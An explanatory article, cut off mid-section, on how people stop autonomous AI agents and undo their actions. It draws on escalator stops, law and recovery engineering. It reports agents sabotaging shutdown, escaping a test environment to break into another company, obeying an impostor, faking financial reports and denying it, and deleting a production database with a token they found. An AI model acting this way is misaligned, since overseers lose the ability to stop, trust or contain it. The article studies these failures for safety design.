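# Reversibility and Shutdown Requirements for Autonomous Systems

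## What has to be stopped, and who has a say

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task over several steps with little human supervision. One example is a driverless car, and another is an AI agent, in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending messages or moving money, and a surrounding program carries them out. Shutdown requirements concern how people stop such a system when it goes wrong in the middle of a task, and reversibility concerns how they put right what it has already done.

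Lawmakers have written mostly about what has to be stopped, and they have done so in terms of switches. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", and members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 called the AI Kill Switch Act. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, objects to this vocabulary, arguing that a switch settles little until the law also establishes who may use it and on what grounds.

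### The button on the escalator

Escalators have a red emergency button at the top and another at the bottom. Pressing one requires no training or permission, and the reason to press it is easy to see, such as a sleeve caught in the steps or a person on the floor. Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, has told the public that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*.

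The MBTA's reminder followed an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. None of them pressed the stop button, and the escalator ran until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that his family and outside experts have asked why the MBTA took more than 22 minutes to reach him.

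This was a missed stop, a failure to halt a system dangerous enough to justify halting. Bystanders often do better. In June 2026, an escalator trapped someone by loose clothing, passers-by hit the stop button, and the person was unhurt, according to the fire department's record in the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). Later that summer, the same Davis escalator caught a second rider. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed the stop button and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Between the two Davis accidents, the MBTA had run a campaign about the buttons. That may have helped, but so must having another rider one step away.

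The opposite mistake is a wrongful stop, which halts a system that was not dangerous enough to justify it. Such a stop can itself injure people. When an escalator stops suddenly, its riders keep moving. In 1994 Eugene Holzhauer was riding an escalator in a Maryland department store, hand on the rail, when it stopped suddenly. He stumbled down ten to twelve steps and injured his shoulder. Nobody found out why it had stopped. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), Judge Chasanow refused to let a jury infer from the accident alone that the store or its maintenance company had been negligent. Hundreds of customers could reach the emergency stop buttons every day, and a push by one of them was at least as likely a cause as a fault in the machine. When anyone can press a stop button, there may be nobody to hold responsible for its misuse. Restarting the escalator, unlike stopping it, required a key.

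Even the basic facts of a stop can stay in dispute. In May 2026, riders fell on a crowded escalator at Thiruvananthapuram station in India. The railway's preliminary finding was that someone had pressed the emergency button, which halted the escalator with a jerk, the Hindustan Times reported in *Escalator halt at Thiruvananthapuram station leaves few passengers injured*. Eyewitnesses said the escalator had suddenly reversed direction with a loud noise, according to The New Indian Express' *Two injured as escalator malfunctions at Thiruvananthapuram Central Railway Station*.

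Engineers can ease the dilemma but not remove it. A brake adjusted too loosely lets a loaded escalator run away, and one adjusted too tightly throws passengers off their feet. *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems* treats both as failures of the same component. For ordinary stops, some escalators use a "glide stop", which brings the steps to rest gently within 60 inches, but an emergency doesn't allow such gradual braking.

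The remaining choice is how visible to make the button. Washington's transit authority (WMATA) at first kept quiet about its buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Today WMATA's *Elevators and Escalators* tells passengers to push the button in an emergency, and says that an alarm will sound and that signs warn against misuse. To deter misuse, London fines anyone who sets off an emergency system "without reasonable cause". A conspicuous button reduces the chance that people will fail to stop the machine when they should, but it also makes wrongful stops easier. Given what happened at Davis station, a conspicuous button seems the better choice for an escalator. That is much less clear for a machine whose sudden stop could hurt thousands of people.

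### The parts of an AI agent

An escalator has one motor, and halting the motor halts the machine. An AI agent has several parts, and different companies often control them.

The core of the system is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A program, or often several working together, gives the model its task, reads the output and acts on it. The program reaches the outside world through tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a connection to a payment service. Many of those tools require accounts, which the program logs in to with credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. All of this runs on servers, which may belong to the developer that built the model, the operator that runs the agent for its own purposes, or a cloud company that rents computers to both.

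Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent's program sends its model an invoice and a list of available tools. The model returns text requesting a payment of 4,000 dollars to the supplier. No money has moved yet. The program checks whether its settings allow the payment, signs in to the bank with the firm's credential and submits the order. The bank moves the money. The program then passes the bank's confirmation back to the model, and the cycle repeats with the next invoice. The firm can have the program hold each request until a person approves it or, less cautiously, let the cycle run all night.

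Perez concludes that output that resists a shutdown, like output that pays a bill, becomes an action only when the program executes it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models. Telling the models to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent this, and most resisted more often when that instruction was in the developer-level standing orders than when it was in the user's message. The set-ups were artificial, so the results don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. But in each case the sabotage needed a program to carry out the model's commands. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures work on it. Someone can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection, whatever text the model goes on producing.

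That reassurance holds only while the agent cannot alter the controls. An agent with administrator rights over its own server, or with permission to issue new credentials, may be able to restore access that someone has just taken away. Each part of the agent is a possible stop site, a place where someone can halt part of the running system, but a halt at one site does not necessarily stop the others.

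### Who stands to lose

The developer loses income when a model is shut down, and may lose customers who decide they cannot rely on it. A shutdown can also affect many more users than those who prompted the concern. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. The operator's loss is more local. The bill-paying firm has to find out which invoices the agent had dealt with, finish the rest by hand and explain itself to suppliers.

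The next group is the dependants, the people and organisations that would be harmed if the system stopped working. They may have no contract with the developer and no control over any part of the agent. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay named after a question officials asked at a meeting at the British foreign ministry, argues in part that other valuable things come to rely on useful systems, and that whoever benefits from those things has some incentive to resist a shutdown. The essay therefore questions who the "we" in its title would be. It also predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems may create as much resistance as economic need. It offers no measurements to support that prediction, but its point about incentives does not depend on it.

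A public authority, such as a safety regulator or a government department, usually has no revenue at stake, but it is answerable for harm it might have prevented if it fails to order a necessary stop. A wrongful stop harms the public it is supposed to protect and invites a court challenge. The authority is also not always neutral. Anthropic had supplied one of the two models in the June affair, with some safeguards lifted, to cyber-defenders under a programme run with the government, so an authority that orders a stop may be cutting off tools its own side uses.

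### Perez's four questions

With so many parties, the existence of a switch says little about whether anyone will be able to use it well. Perez proposes to judge any arrangement for stopping by four questions: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. (Perez's own labels are technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing.)

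The technical question is where to stop the system, how fast to stop it, and what damage stopping it may do. The answers are short for an escalator, but for an agent they differ at each point where it can be stopped, since cutting off a payment tool and switching off a server interrupt different things.

Deciding who can stop a system is harder, because permission can be too narrow or too loose. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child can see the danger but can't stop it, because the oven has no emergency stop that anyone can press. Natalie Shapira and colleagues documented a real case of the opposite problem, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Letting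 anyone stop an escalator is acceptable because a prankster can do only limited harm with it, but an agent that holds accounts and files needs some way to check who is giving the order.

The escalator is a poor guide to recognizing when an agent should be stopped. A trapped rider is visible, but an agent may drift from its task through steps that each look sensible, so no single step would justify a stop. The record of the agent's actions may also be unreliable. In one experiment that Perez cites, AI agents doing financial work under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when questioned.

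The fourth question is whose judgment should count when different parties know different things. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later.

Good answers to all four questions do not guarantee a stop. At Davis station the button worked, anyone was allowed to press it, the danger was visible and no expertise was needed. Even trained professionals with a clear duty can fail to act. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach and go around, but only about 3% of such approaches end in a go-around, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. The four questions identify what must be in place before a stop can happen,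 but a person may still not act, which is a reason to make some stops automatic.

### Pausing, shutting down and undoing

People often use "stop" to mean three different operations. Pausing an agent suspends its work but keeps the task, the record of progress, and usually the credentials, so that it can resume. Shutting it down ends the run, and nothing further happens unless someone starts it again. Undoing reverses the effects of the agent's actions, for example by recovering a payment or restoring a deleted file.

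Stopping an escalator, freeing someone caught in it and restarting it can each require different people. When passers-by pressed the button in the June accident, the steps stopped but still held the trapped person's clothing. Fire crews and MBTA staff had to come and free the person. Restarting an escalator may require someone else, the holder of the key.

Whether to pause an agent or shut it down depends partly on how strong the evidence is. A pause is easy to reverse, which makes it attractive when someone suspects a problem but can't prove it. However, the agent keeps its access and can use it again if anyone resumes the run, rightly or wrongly. A shutdown that also revokes the agent's credentials removes that access, but it can destroy the only record of the agent's unfinished work if the program kept that record in temporary memory and nobody saved it first.

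Neither undoes what the agent has already done. Suppose that every part of the bill-paying agent halts at ten o'clock, instantly and without resistance. Forty payments that the bank completed since nine are now in the suppliers' accounts. The emails that went out with them are in other people's mailboxes, and some of the recipients have read them. Halting the agent does not change any of this, because the payments and emails are now in systems that belong to others. Getting the money back takes the cooperation of a bank or a supplier, and there is no way to make recipients forget what they have read.

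The effects can also be physical. Perez describes a hypothetical agent in charge of a country's energy supply that diverts power to its own computers, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which need days to recover. Real countries do depend on desalination, and it can fail without any AI involved. In September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

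Even a perfect stop may not prevent all harm. If the billing agent told the bank at half past nine to make another payment at noon, the bank will make it whether or not the agent still exists. That payment is a pending action, one already ordered but not yet complete. Someone has to cancel it before noon, and if the shutdown revoked the only credential that allows this, the firm will have to contact the bank another way.

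## What it means for an action to be reversible within a time bound

An action is reversible within a time bound if a named party can undo it within a stated time and at a stated cost, leaving no more than a stated amount of harm. Suppose a firm's agent schedules a payment to a supplier for noon. The firm can cancel the payment at eleven o'clock, but by one o'clock it has to ask the supplier to return the money. Calling the payment "reversible" is therefore too vague without these details.

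Published descriptions of AI agents rarely supply those details. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents, checking among other things whether each described a way to undo, compensate for or otherwise repair what an agent had done. Two described one clearly, and another 38 did so partially, for instance by mentioning rollback without specifying which effects it covers. The systems may recover better than their documents suggest, and one person did most of the coding of the documents.

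### The five parameters

Undoing an action can mean restoring the state just before the action or creating the state that would exist now if the action had never happened. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafts rules of international law, chose the first definition in its commentary on what a country owes after a wrongful act. Its reason was that a tribunal can establish the earlier state as a fact, whereas the second definition requires a hypothetical inquiry. Losses suffered in between, such as being unable to use goods that someone seized and later returned, are handled through compensation.

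For shared computer files, the opposite choice is usually better. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what happens when an agent edits a file and another writer then edits a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brought back the earlier file exactly, but erased the other writer's work every time. Merging the saved copy with the current file removed the agent's edit and kept the rest. The inquiry that the Commission wanted to spare tribunals is fairly easy here, because software can compute what the file would look like without the agent's edit. It is harder when both edits touch the same line. In those tests, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

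The definition must also specify who can undo the action. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that some party already has the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may contain every old value without giving anyone the authority to restore them. Once the firm has lost its login, only the bank can cancel the noon payment. If a rule required payments to be "reversible" without saying by whom, the firm could still count that payment as reversible.

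A time bound can involve two deadlines, one for starting the reversal and one for finishing it. The CFPB's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*, a rule from the US consumer finance regulator, lets people who send money abroad cancel if the provider receives their request within 30 minutes of payment. The provider then has three business days to refund them in full, including fees. Someone whose rent is due tomorrow will care more about the second deadline. The right to cancel also ends early if the recipient has already collected the money or it has been deposited in their account. The recovery window, meaning the time during which someone can still undo the action, often depends on other people in this way, and setting a time bound does not lengthen it.

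An action that can technically be undone may still count as irreversible if undoing it costs too much. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, call an action *k*-bounded reversible if undoing it costs at most *k*. Their example is a shopping agent for which every step costs 1 unit, except returning an item that has shipped, which costs 10. Suppose the agent places an order and then has to get back to having the item in its cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent must cancel it, search for the item again and add it to the cart, at a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. The agent can't know in advance which case it will face, so the order is *k*-bounded reversible only if *k* is at least 12.

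Even the cost of 12 assumes that the item stays in stock until the agent gets it into the cart. The item may sell out first, and then the agent has to search again, perhaps many times. The agent will eventually succeed if every possible outcome occurs sooner or later, but the total cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a low-cost recovery that might work from one with a guaranteed maximum cost. Only the guarantee is much use in a safety requirement. Whether the purchase counts as reversible also depends on which state must be restored. If the customer only wants the purchase cancelled and doesn't care about the cart, the cost is at most 10.

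The remainder is the harm that persists after an action is undone. Sometimes it is trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi created a database table with automatically numbered rows and then deleted it, an empty internal table stayed behind. But if an agent cut a hospital's power for ten minutes and then restored it, some patients might suffer lasting harm. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* lists the gravity of an impact and the number of people affected separately from how easily those people could regain what they had. The hospital outage would satisfy a requirement that covers only the power supply, but would violate one that limits the remaining harm to patients.

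With all five parameters specified, a claim about a payment might be that the firm's bookkeeper can cancel it within 30 minutes, for no fee, leaving only an entry in the bank's records. Someone can check that claim, and it may become false if the bookkeeper is on holiday.

### Restoring, compensating and limiting damage

Restoration brings back the earlier state, as when someone deletes a file that an agent has just created. Compensation is a second action that offsets the effects of the first without restoring the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. Limiting damage only stops the harm from growing.

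One incident may call for several of these. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a routine software update from a supplier whose server criminals have taken over. The update adds the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that attacks others. Disconnecting the computer from the network ends its part in the attack almost at once, but leaves the malicious software in place. Restoring a trusted backup removes the software, but someone still has to change any passwords the criminals may have copied, and the backup doesn't help the people whose systems the computer attacked.

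People disagree about how much recovery is enough. Li and colleagues asked 230 people to compare recovery plans for written scenarios, and found that they tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. However, when two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). None of them had suffered the harm in question, which might well have changed their answers. This much disagreement is a good reason to decide before an incident how much harm can be left unrepaired, since afterwards the party who has to pay for the recovery will be tempted to call it complete.

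Designers may also be tempted to present compensation as restoration. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary apps, has the undo screen mark every effect that the system cannot make good automatically, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". It classes completed financial settlements as irreversible, as do Zhai and colleagues. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a supplier can refund a settled payment. Such a payment is compensable, but the supplier decides whether and when to refund it. If the firm needs the money this week, the payment may be irreversible in practice.

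Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a country that has done wrong must restore the earlier situation unless this is materially impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to what the injured side gains from restoration instead of compensation. Practical difficulty alone is not an excuse. Putting restoration before compensation would suit autonomous systems too, because an operator who could choose freely would often find it cheaper to apologize and offer a voucher than to repair the damage.

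### The timing condition

A recovery window is useful only if people, or programs acting for them, can get through everything they have to do before it closes. Someone has to notice that the action was wrong, decide to undo it, and carry out the undoing:

detection time + decision time + recovery time ≤ recovery window

The window for reversing an action starts when the action is taken, so detection uses up part of it, and the oldest actions have the least time left when an alarm sounds. Car engineers work with a similar limit, the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from a fault in a vehicle's electronics to the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can establish when a fault occurred but rely on subjective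 judgement for when the hazard begins. The end of a recovery window is often a similar guess, even though its start is recorded.

Suppose a fault makes an agent pay the wrong accounts from minute 0, at 200 payments an hour. The firm can cancel each payment for 30 minutes after it is made. A monitoring program detects the fault at minute 20. The manager who has to approve any response does so at minute 35, ordering that the agent be stopped and that all payments made since the fault began be cancelled. The cancellations take 5 minutes and go through together at minute 40.

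By minute 35 the agent has made about 117 payments. At minute 40 the firm can recover only payments less than 30 minutes old, so it loses the about 33 payments made in the first ten minutes. For the first payment, the left side of the condition is 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 minutes, which exceeds the 30-minute window by ten minutes. Multiplying this overrun by the payment rate gives the number of payments lost.

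| Response | Payments made | Payments lost |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves the stop and the cancellations at minute 35 | 117 | 33 |
| The program stops the agent at minute 20, and the manager approves the cancellations at minute 35 | 67 | 33 |
| The manager approves both at minute 25 | 83 | 0 |
| The program stops the agent and starts the cancellations at minute 20 | 67 | 0 |

An automatic stop alone saves none of the 33 payments. It prevents 50 new ones, but the firm would have recovered those anyway, and the cancellation windows on the old ones keep closing while the agent is idle. Automatic cancellation at detection saves every payment, finishing at minute 25 with five minutes to spare. A manager who decided within five minutes would also save every payment, but with no time to spare. If the cancellations went through one by one instead of together, their order would matter. The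 firm would lose only about 17 payments if it started at minute 35 with the oldest one that could still be cancelled.

If the alarm is false, automatic cancellation would stop up to 67 good payments. The firm would have to make them again, pay some late fees, and deal with confused suppliers. For ordinary invoices, that is a much smaller loss than 33 payments that can't be recovered, so automatic cancellation seems right unless false alarms are frequent. The case for it is weaker when the payments are wages due that day or a deposit on a house.

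The example also assumes, optimistically, that every payment can be cancelled for a full 30 minutes. Under the remittance rule, the sender loses the right to cancel once the recipient collects the money, and a thief has every reason to collect it quickly. At Davis station the window was probably only a few minutes, far shorter than the delay. When the window may be that short, human review is dependable only if it happens before the action. Shi and DiFranzo note that an approval request that appears after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late".

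### Hard cases

Suppose an agent posts a database password on a public web page. Taking the page down does not retrieve the password from anyone who copied it, so Waghmare and Sufi treat disclosure as something no backup can undo. But if what matters is that outsiders can't get into the database, the firm can restore that state by changing the password, provided nobody has used the old one yet. It should check its access records to confirm this. A leaked medical diagnosis has no such remedy, because it remains true and known to whoever read it, however quickly the page comes down.

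Anyone with access to a backup can restore a deleted file for as long as the backup exists, but loses whatever changed after the last copy. Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the other person's row. A recovery route may also exist in one setting and not in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab that held an unsaved draft, reopening it restored text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. A draft in a formatted-text editor was lost in all three. A backup is weak evidence of reversibility if nobody has tried to restore it in the setting where it will be needed.

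A completed share trade is hard to reverse because the counterparty usually traded in good faith and has no obligation to undo it. The law recognised a similar obstacle in the Forests of Central Rhodope case of 1933, which the International Law Commission discusses. The claimant could not recover wrongfully taken forests, partly because third parties had since acquired rights to them. Unless the exchange itself cancels the trade, the firm can only make an opposite trade at the current price, which compensates for the mistake rather than reversing it. After a mistaken purchase, the firm can sell the shares and lose at most what it paid, but after a mistaken sale it has to buy them back at a price with no upper limit, so no fixed budget can guarantee that the sale is reversible.

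Suppose a welfare system wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit, and the agency pays the arrears in full six months later. If reversal means restoring the state before the error, payment and a corrected record are enough. If it means restoring the state that would exist without the error, they may not be, because without the error the tenant might still have her flat. Repayment within a few days would have met both standards, or nearly so. The time available for reversal depends on how long the landlord will wait for the rent, whatever deadline the agency has set. People with no savings have the least time, and they are also the most likely to be receiving the benefit.

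Withdrawing a message works completely until someone reads it. After that, the sender can only send a correction, and usually does not know whether the message has been read. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can still delete the stored message. This is too strict for a message that nobody has opened, but it is a sensible default because the agent cannot count on withdrawing a message before the recipient chooses to read it.

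Many reversible steps can add up to something irreversible. In the payments example, suppose that the program stops the agent at minute 20 and a clerk immediately starts cancelling payments. With no bulk cancellation available, each payment takes the clerk one minute. The clerk could have cancelled any one of the 67 payments, but the last cancellation window closes at minute 50, so the clerk can cancel at most 30 of them, and the firm lacks the capacity to reverse the whole run.

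The order of changes can cause the same problem. Programmers keep the history of their code in the system Git, where a common way to undo the latest saved change is to step back by one. Waghmare and Sufi tried this after an agent had saved a change and a colleague had saved another on top of it. This removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's in place. A test of reversibility should therefore cover a whole run of the agent at its normal speed, with other people working alongside it.

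### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Reversible actions often cost more than irreversible ones. Storing old data costs more than deleting it, and a refundable ticket costs more than an ordinary one. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible decisions that people make before they know what they are giving up, such as building on wild land. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value or quasi-option value, which can justify the extra cost.

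Their reasoning applies equally to an agent that proposes to delete an old data archive with no backup. Suppose that deletion saves the firm 30 dollars in storage this year and 30 next year. At the start of next year the firm will learn whether a customer needs the data. There is a one in four chance that the data will then be worth 200 dollars, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. The firm has three choices:

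- Delete now: 30 + 30 = 60 dollars.
- Commit now to keeping the archive for both years: 0.25 × 200 = 50 dollars on average.
- Keep it for a year and then decide: 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 30 = 72.50 dollars on average.

Someone who compared only the first two would delete the archive. Waiting does better because the firm can keep the data if it turns out to be valuable and delete it if it doesn't. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had missed this by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average. The general result is that the average of the best choice is at least as large as the best of the averages. If *K* is next year's value of keeping and *D* next year's value of deleting, then

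E[max(*K*, *D*)] ≥ max(E[*K*], E[*D*])

where E stands for the average over what might happen. The result does not depend on any dislike of risk. A firm indifferent to risk should still wait.

The advantage of waiting can be measured in two ways. If the firm keeps the archive this year, learning before it decides is worth 72.50 − 50 = 22.50 dollars. Compared with deleting now, waiting gains 72.50 − 60 = 12.50 dollars. Fisher argued that the environmental and financial versions of option value were equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The environmental version is the value of learning if one preserves, here 22.50 dollars, and the financial version is the net value of preserving when one will learn, here 12.50 dollars. The firm should use the second figure because it is the most the firm should pay to keep its choice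 open.

Option value depends on learning something in the meantime. If the firm would know no more next year than it does today, keeping the archive is worth 50 dollars and the firm should delete it now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing where it cannot resolve the ignorance. Pausing a suspect agent is likewise worth the disruption if somebody uses the pause to investigate. Option value is also not always large. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified extra conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

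### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The archive example leaves out any harm that keeping the data might cause. Suppose the archive contains personal records, and there is a 10% chance that thieves will copy it during the first year. The theft would be as permanent as deletion and would cost 150 dollars. The average loss is 15 dollars, more than the 12.50 dollars gained by waiting. Waiting then yields 57.50 dollars, compared with 60 for deletion, so the firm should delete at once.

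The OECD chapter raises the same difficulty about climate policy, where both acting and waiting may have irreversible effects. Some people argue for postponing expensive measures until the science is clearer, because the money can't be recovered once it is spent, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible. Option value can still be calculated in such cases, but it supports waiting only if the calculation includes the choices lost by waiting as well as those lost by acting.

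In the payments example, waiting caused the damage. Between minute 20 and minute 35, while the program waited for a person's approval, 33 payments became unrecoverable or came too close to the deadline to save. Cancelling was largely reversible, because the firm could have paid again. An operator who equates caution with doing nothing would misjudge this case, and would also overlook the lasting damage that halting an agent partway through a job can do.

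### Reversibility as a training objective

Some researchers tried to build a preference for reversible actions into reinforcement learning systems. These systems learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, so a designer can discourage lasting side effects by subtracting a penalty. In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy, or learned way of acting, to do a task and a second to put everything back afterwards. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) explains that the second policy's estimate of its chances of success showed when the first was about to do something irreversible.

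A simple reversibility penalty depends on whether the system can still return to a safe or starting state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that such a penalty ignores the amount of damage. Once a robot has broken one vase, it can no longer return to the starting state, so breaking ten more adds nothing to the penalty. They proposed relative reachability, which compares the states the system can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, and increases the penalty as options are lost. *Learning the Arrow of Time* proposed learning the measure from experience instead, by training a function that tends to rise when something hard to reverse happens.

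Krakovna and colleagues noted that earlier methods suited environments that changed only through the system's own actions, and tasks that required no irreversible steps. An office agent's work meets neither condition. Other employees edit the same files, and the firm wants the agent to take irreversible steps such as sending messages and paying bills. It is also hard to count how many states an action has made unreachable, because no one can list all the possible states of the firm, its bank and its customers.

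Much of the recent work on agents built on language models has moved from training to checking each action before the surrounding program carries it out. *POLAR* (2026), by Kang and colleagues, plans a sequence of recovery steps before the agent uses a tool, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. The version they tested did not simulate the complete state after the action, so a recovery plan that looked sound could still fail. Canonaco and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, under which an agent asks a person before acting whenever it cannot guarantee that the cost of undoing the action would stay within an acceptable limit.

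## How undo is built into systems that act

An agent can guarantee that an action will be easy to undo only if someone prepared beforehand by keeping a copy of the data, delaying when the action takes effect, or working out a second action that offsets the first. Software can also sort an agent's actions by how recoverable they are and ask a person about the risky ones, but the sorting is reliable only if these preparations are.

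### Snapshots and logs

A snapshot is a complete copy of some data at one moment. A log is a record of individual changes, ideally with both the old and new values. Restoring a snapshot is simple, but it discards every later change, including correct ones. With a log, a program can replay changes onto the snapshot up to the moment before the mistake, or reverse only the mistaken change.

Old backup copies are usually further apart in time than recent ones, because storage costs money. Railway, which hosts databases and other software, lets customers schedule copies of their data. It keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days, according to Railway's *Backups*. Suppose a firm uses all three schedules and an agent corrupts its customer records. If someone notices after three days, the newest clean copy is at most a day older than the error. After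 ten days, the daily copies from before the error have expired, and the newest clean copy may be a week older than the error. After forty days, it may be a month older.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a log-style undo on a small database. Their program saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, and later restored that value only if the row still held what the agent had written. This worked when nobody else had changed the database and when someone had changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the program left the newer value alone. The database's own rollback command could not undo the agent's change because it cancels only changes that are not yet final, and the agent's tool had made this one final before anyone could object.

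A similar guard for files restored the saved copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. It never destroyed a colleague's work, but if a colleague had edited the file, it left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. That is a good default for most office files, since a mistake can still be corrected later while overwritten work may be lost, but a poor one when the mistake does harm every minute it remains, such as a wrong dose in a patient's record.

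### Soft deletion and holds

Soft deletion hides data from ordinary use but keeps it for a while. A program marks a customer's record as deleted, other programs skip marked records, and a clean-up program erases them later. Until then, removing the mark undoes the deletion.

A hold delays an action so that it can be cancelled. Email programs with an "undo send" button typically wait some seconds before sending. Because a hold delays good actions too, it suits sending a newsletter better than dispatching an ambulance. With soft deletion, the user sees the result at once, so the main drawback is the extra storage.

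If nobody responds, a timed hold runs out and the action goes ahead, while other holds last until a person confirms. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes both kinds at Railway, where he works. Railway's dashboard waits 48 hours before deleting a project, and the user can cancel the deletion during that time. It also collects other changes into a list, which the user can review, and applies them only when the user confirms. A timed hold is safe only if somebody is likely to look before it expires. A hold that requires confirmation is safe even if nobody looks, but it stalls all the work while the person is away.

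### The PocketOS deletion

A case at Railway shows how much can depend on where a company installs these protections. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes what happened. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file to send the deletion order to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services.

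The volume held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they were only text for the model to read, and no other software enforced them.

Abdelwahab confirms the main facts and adds that the same deletion would have been reversible for 48 hours if made through the dashboard, while the API carried it out immediately. Another customer had discovered this before PocketOS, after losing a volume on April 13. A Railway employee explained in the help forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard.

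Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could create tokens for a single workspace or project, though he concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious. Crane believed that Railway had stored the backups on the deleted volume and that they were gone, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway did recover the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports. Crane had published his account before the recovery, when Railway had gone more than 30 hours without being able to tell him whether it was possible.

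The data came back, but PocketOS could not count on reversing the deletion by any particular time, because only Railway could undo it and Railway had promised no deadline. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Restoring the old backup also left recent customers missing from the database while Stripe, the payment company, kept charging them. Replacing the restored backup with the recovered database would have erased whatever people had entered in the meantime.

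Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window and delayed the deletion of backups too. That would have been enough to reverse this deletion, since Crane contacted the company's chief executive within ten minutes. The delay adds only two days of storage for data that customers usually did mean to delete.

### Sagas

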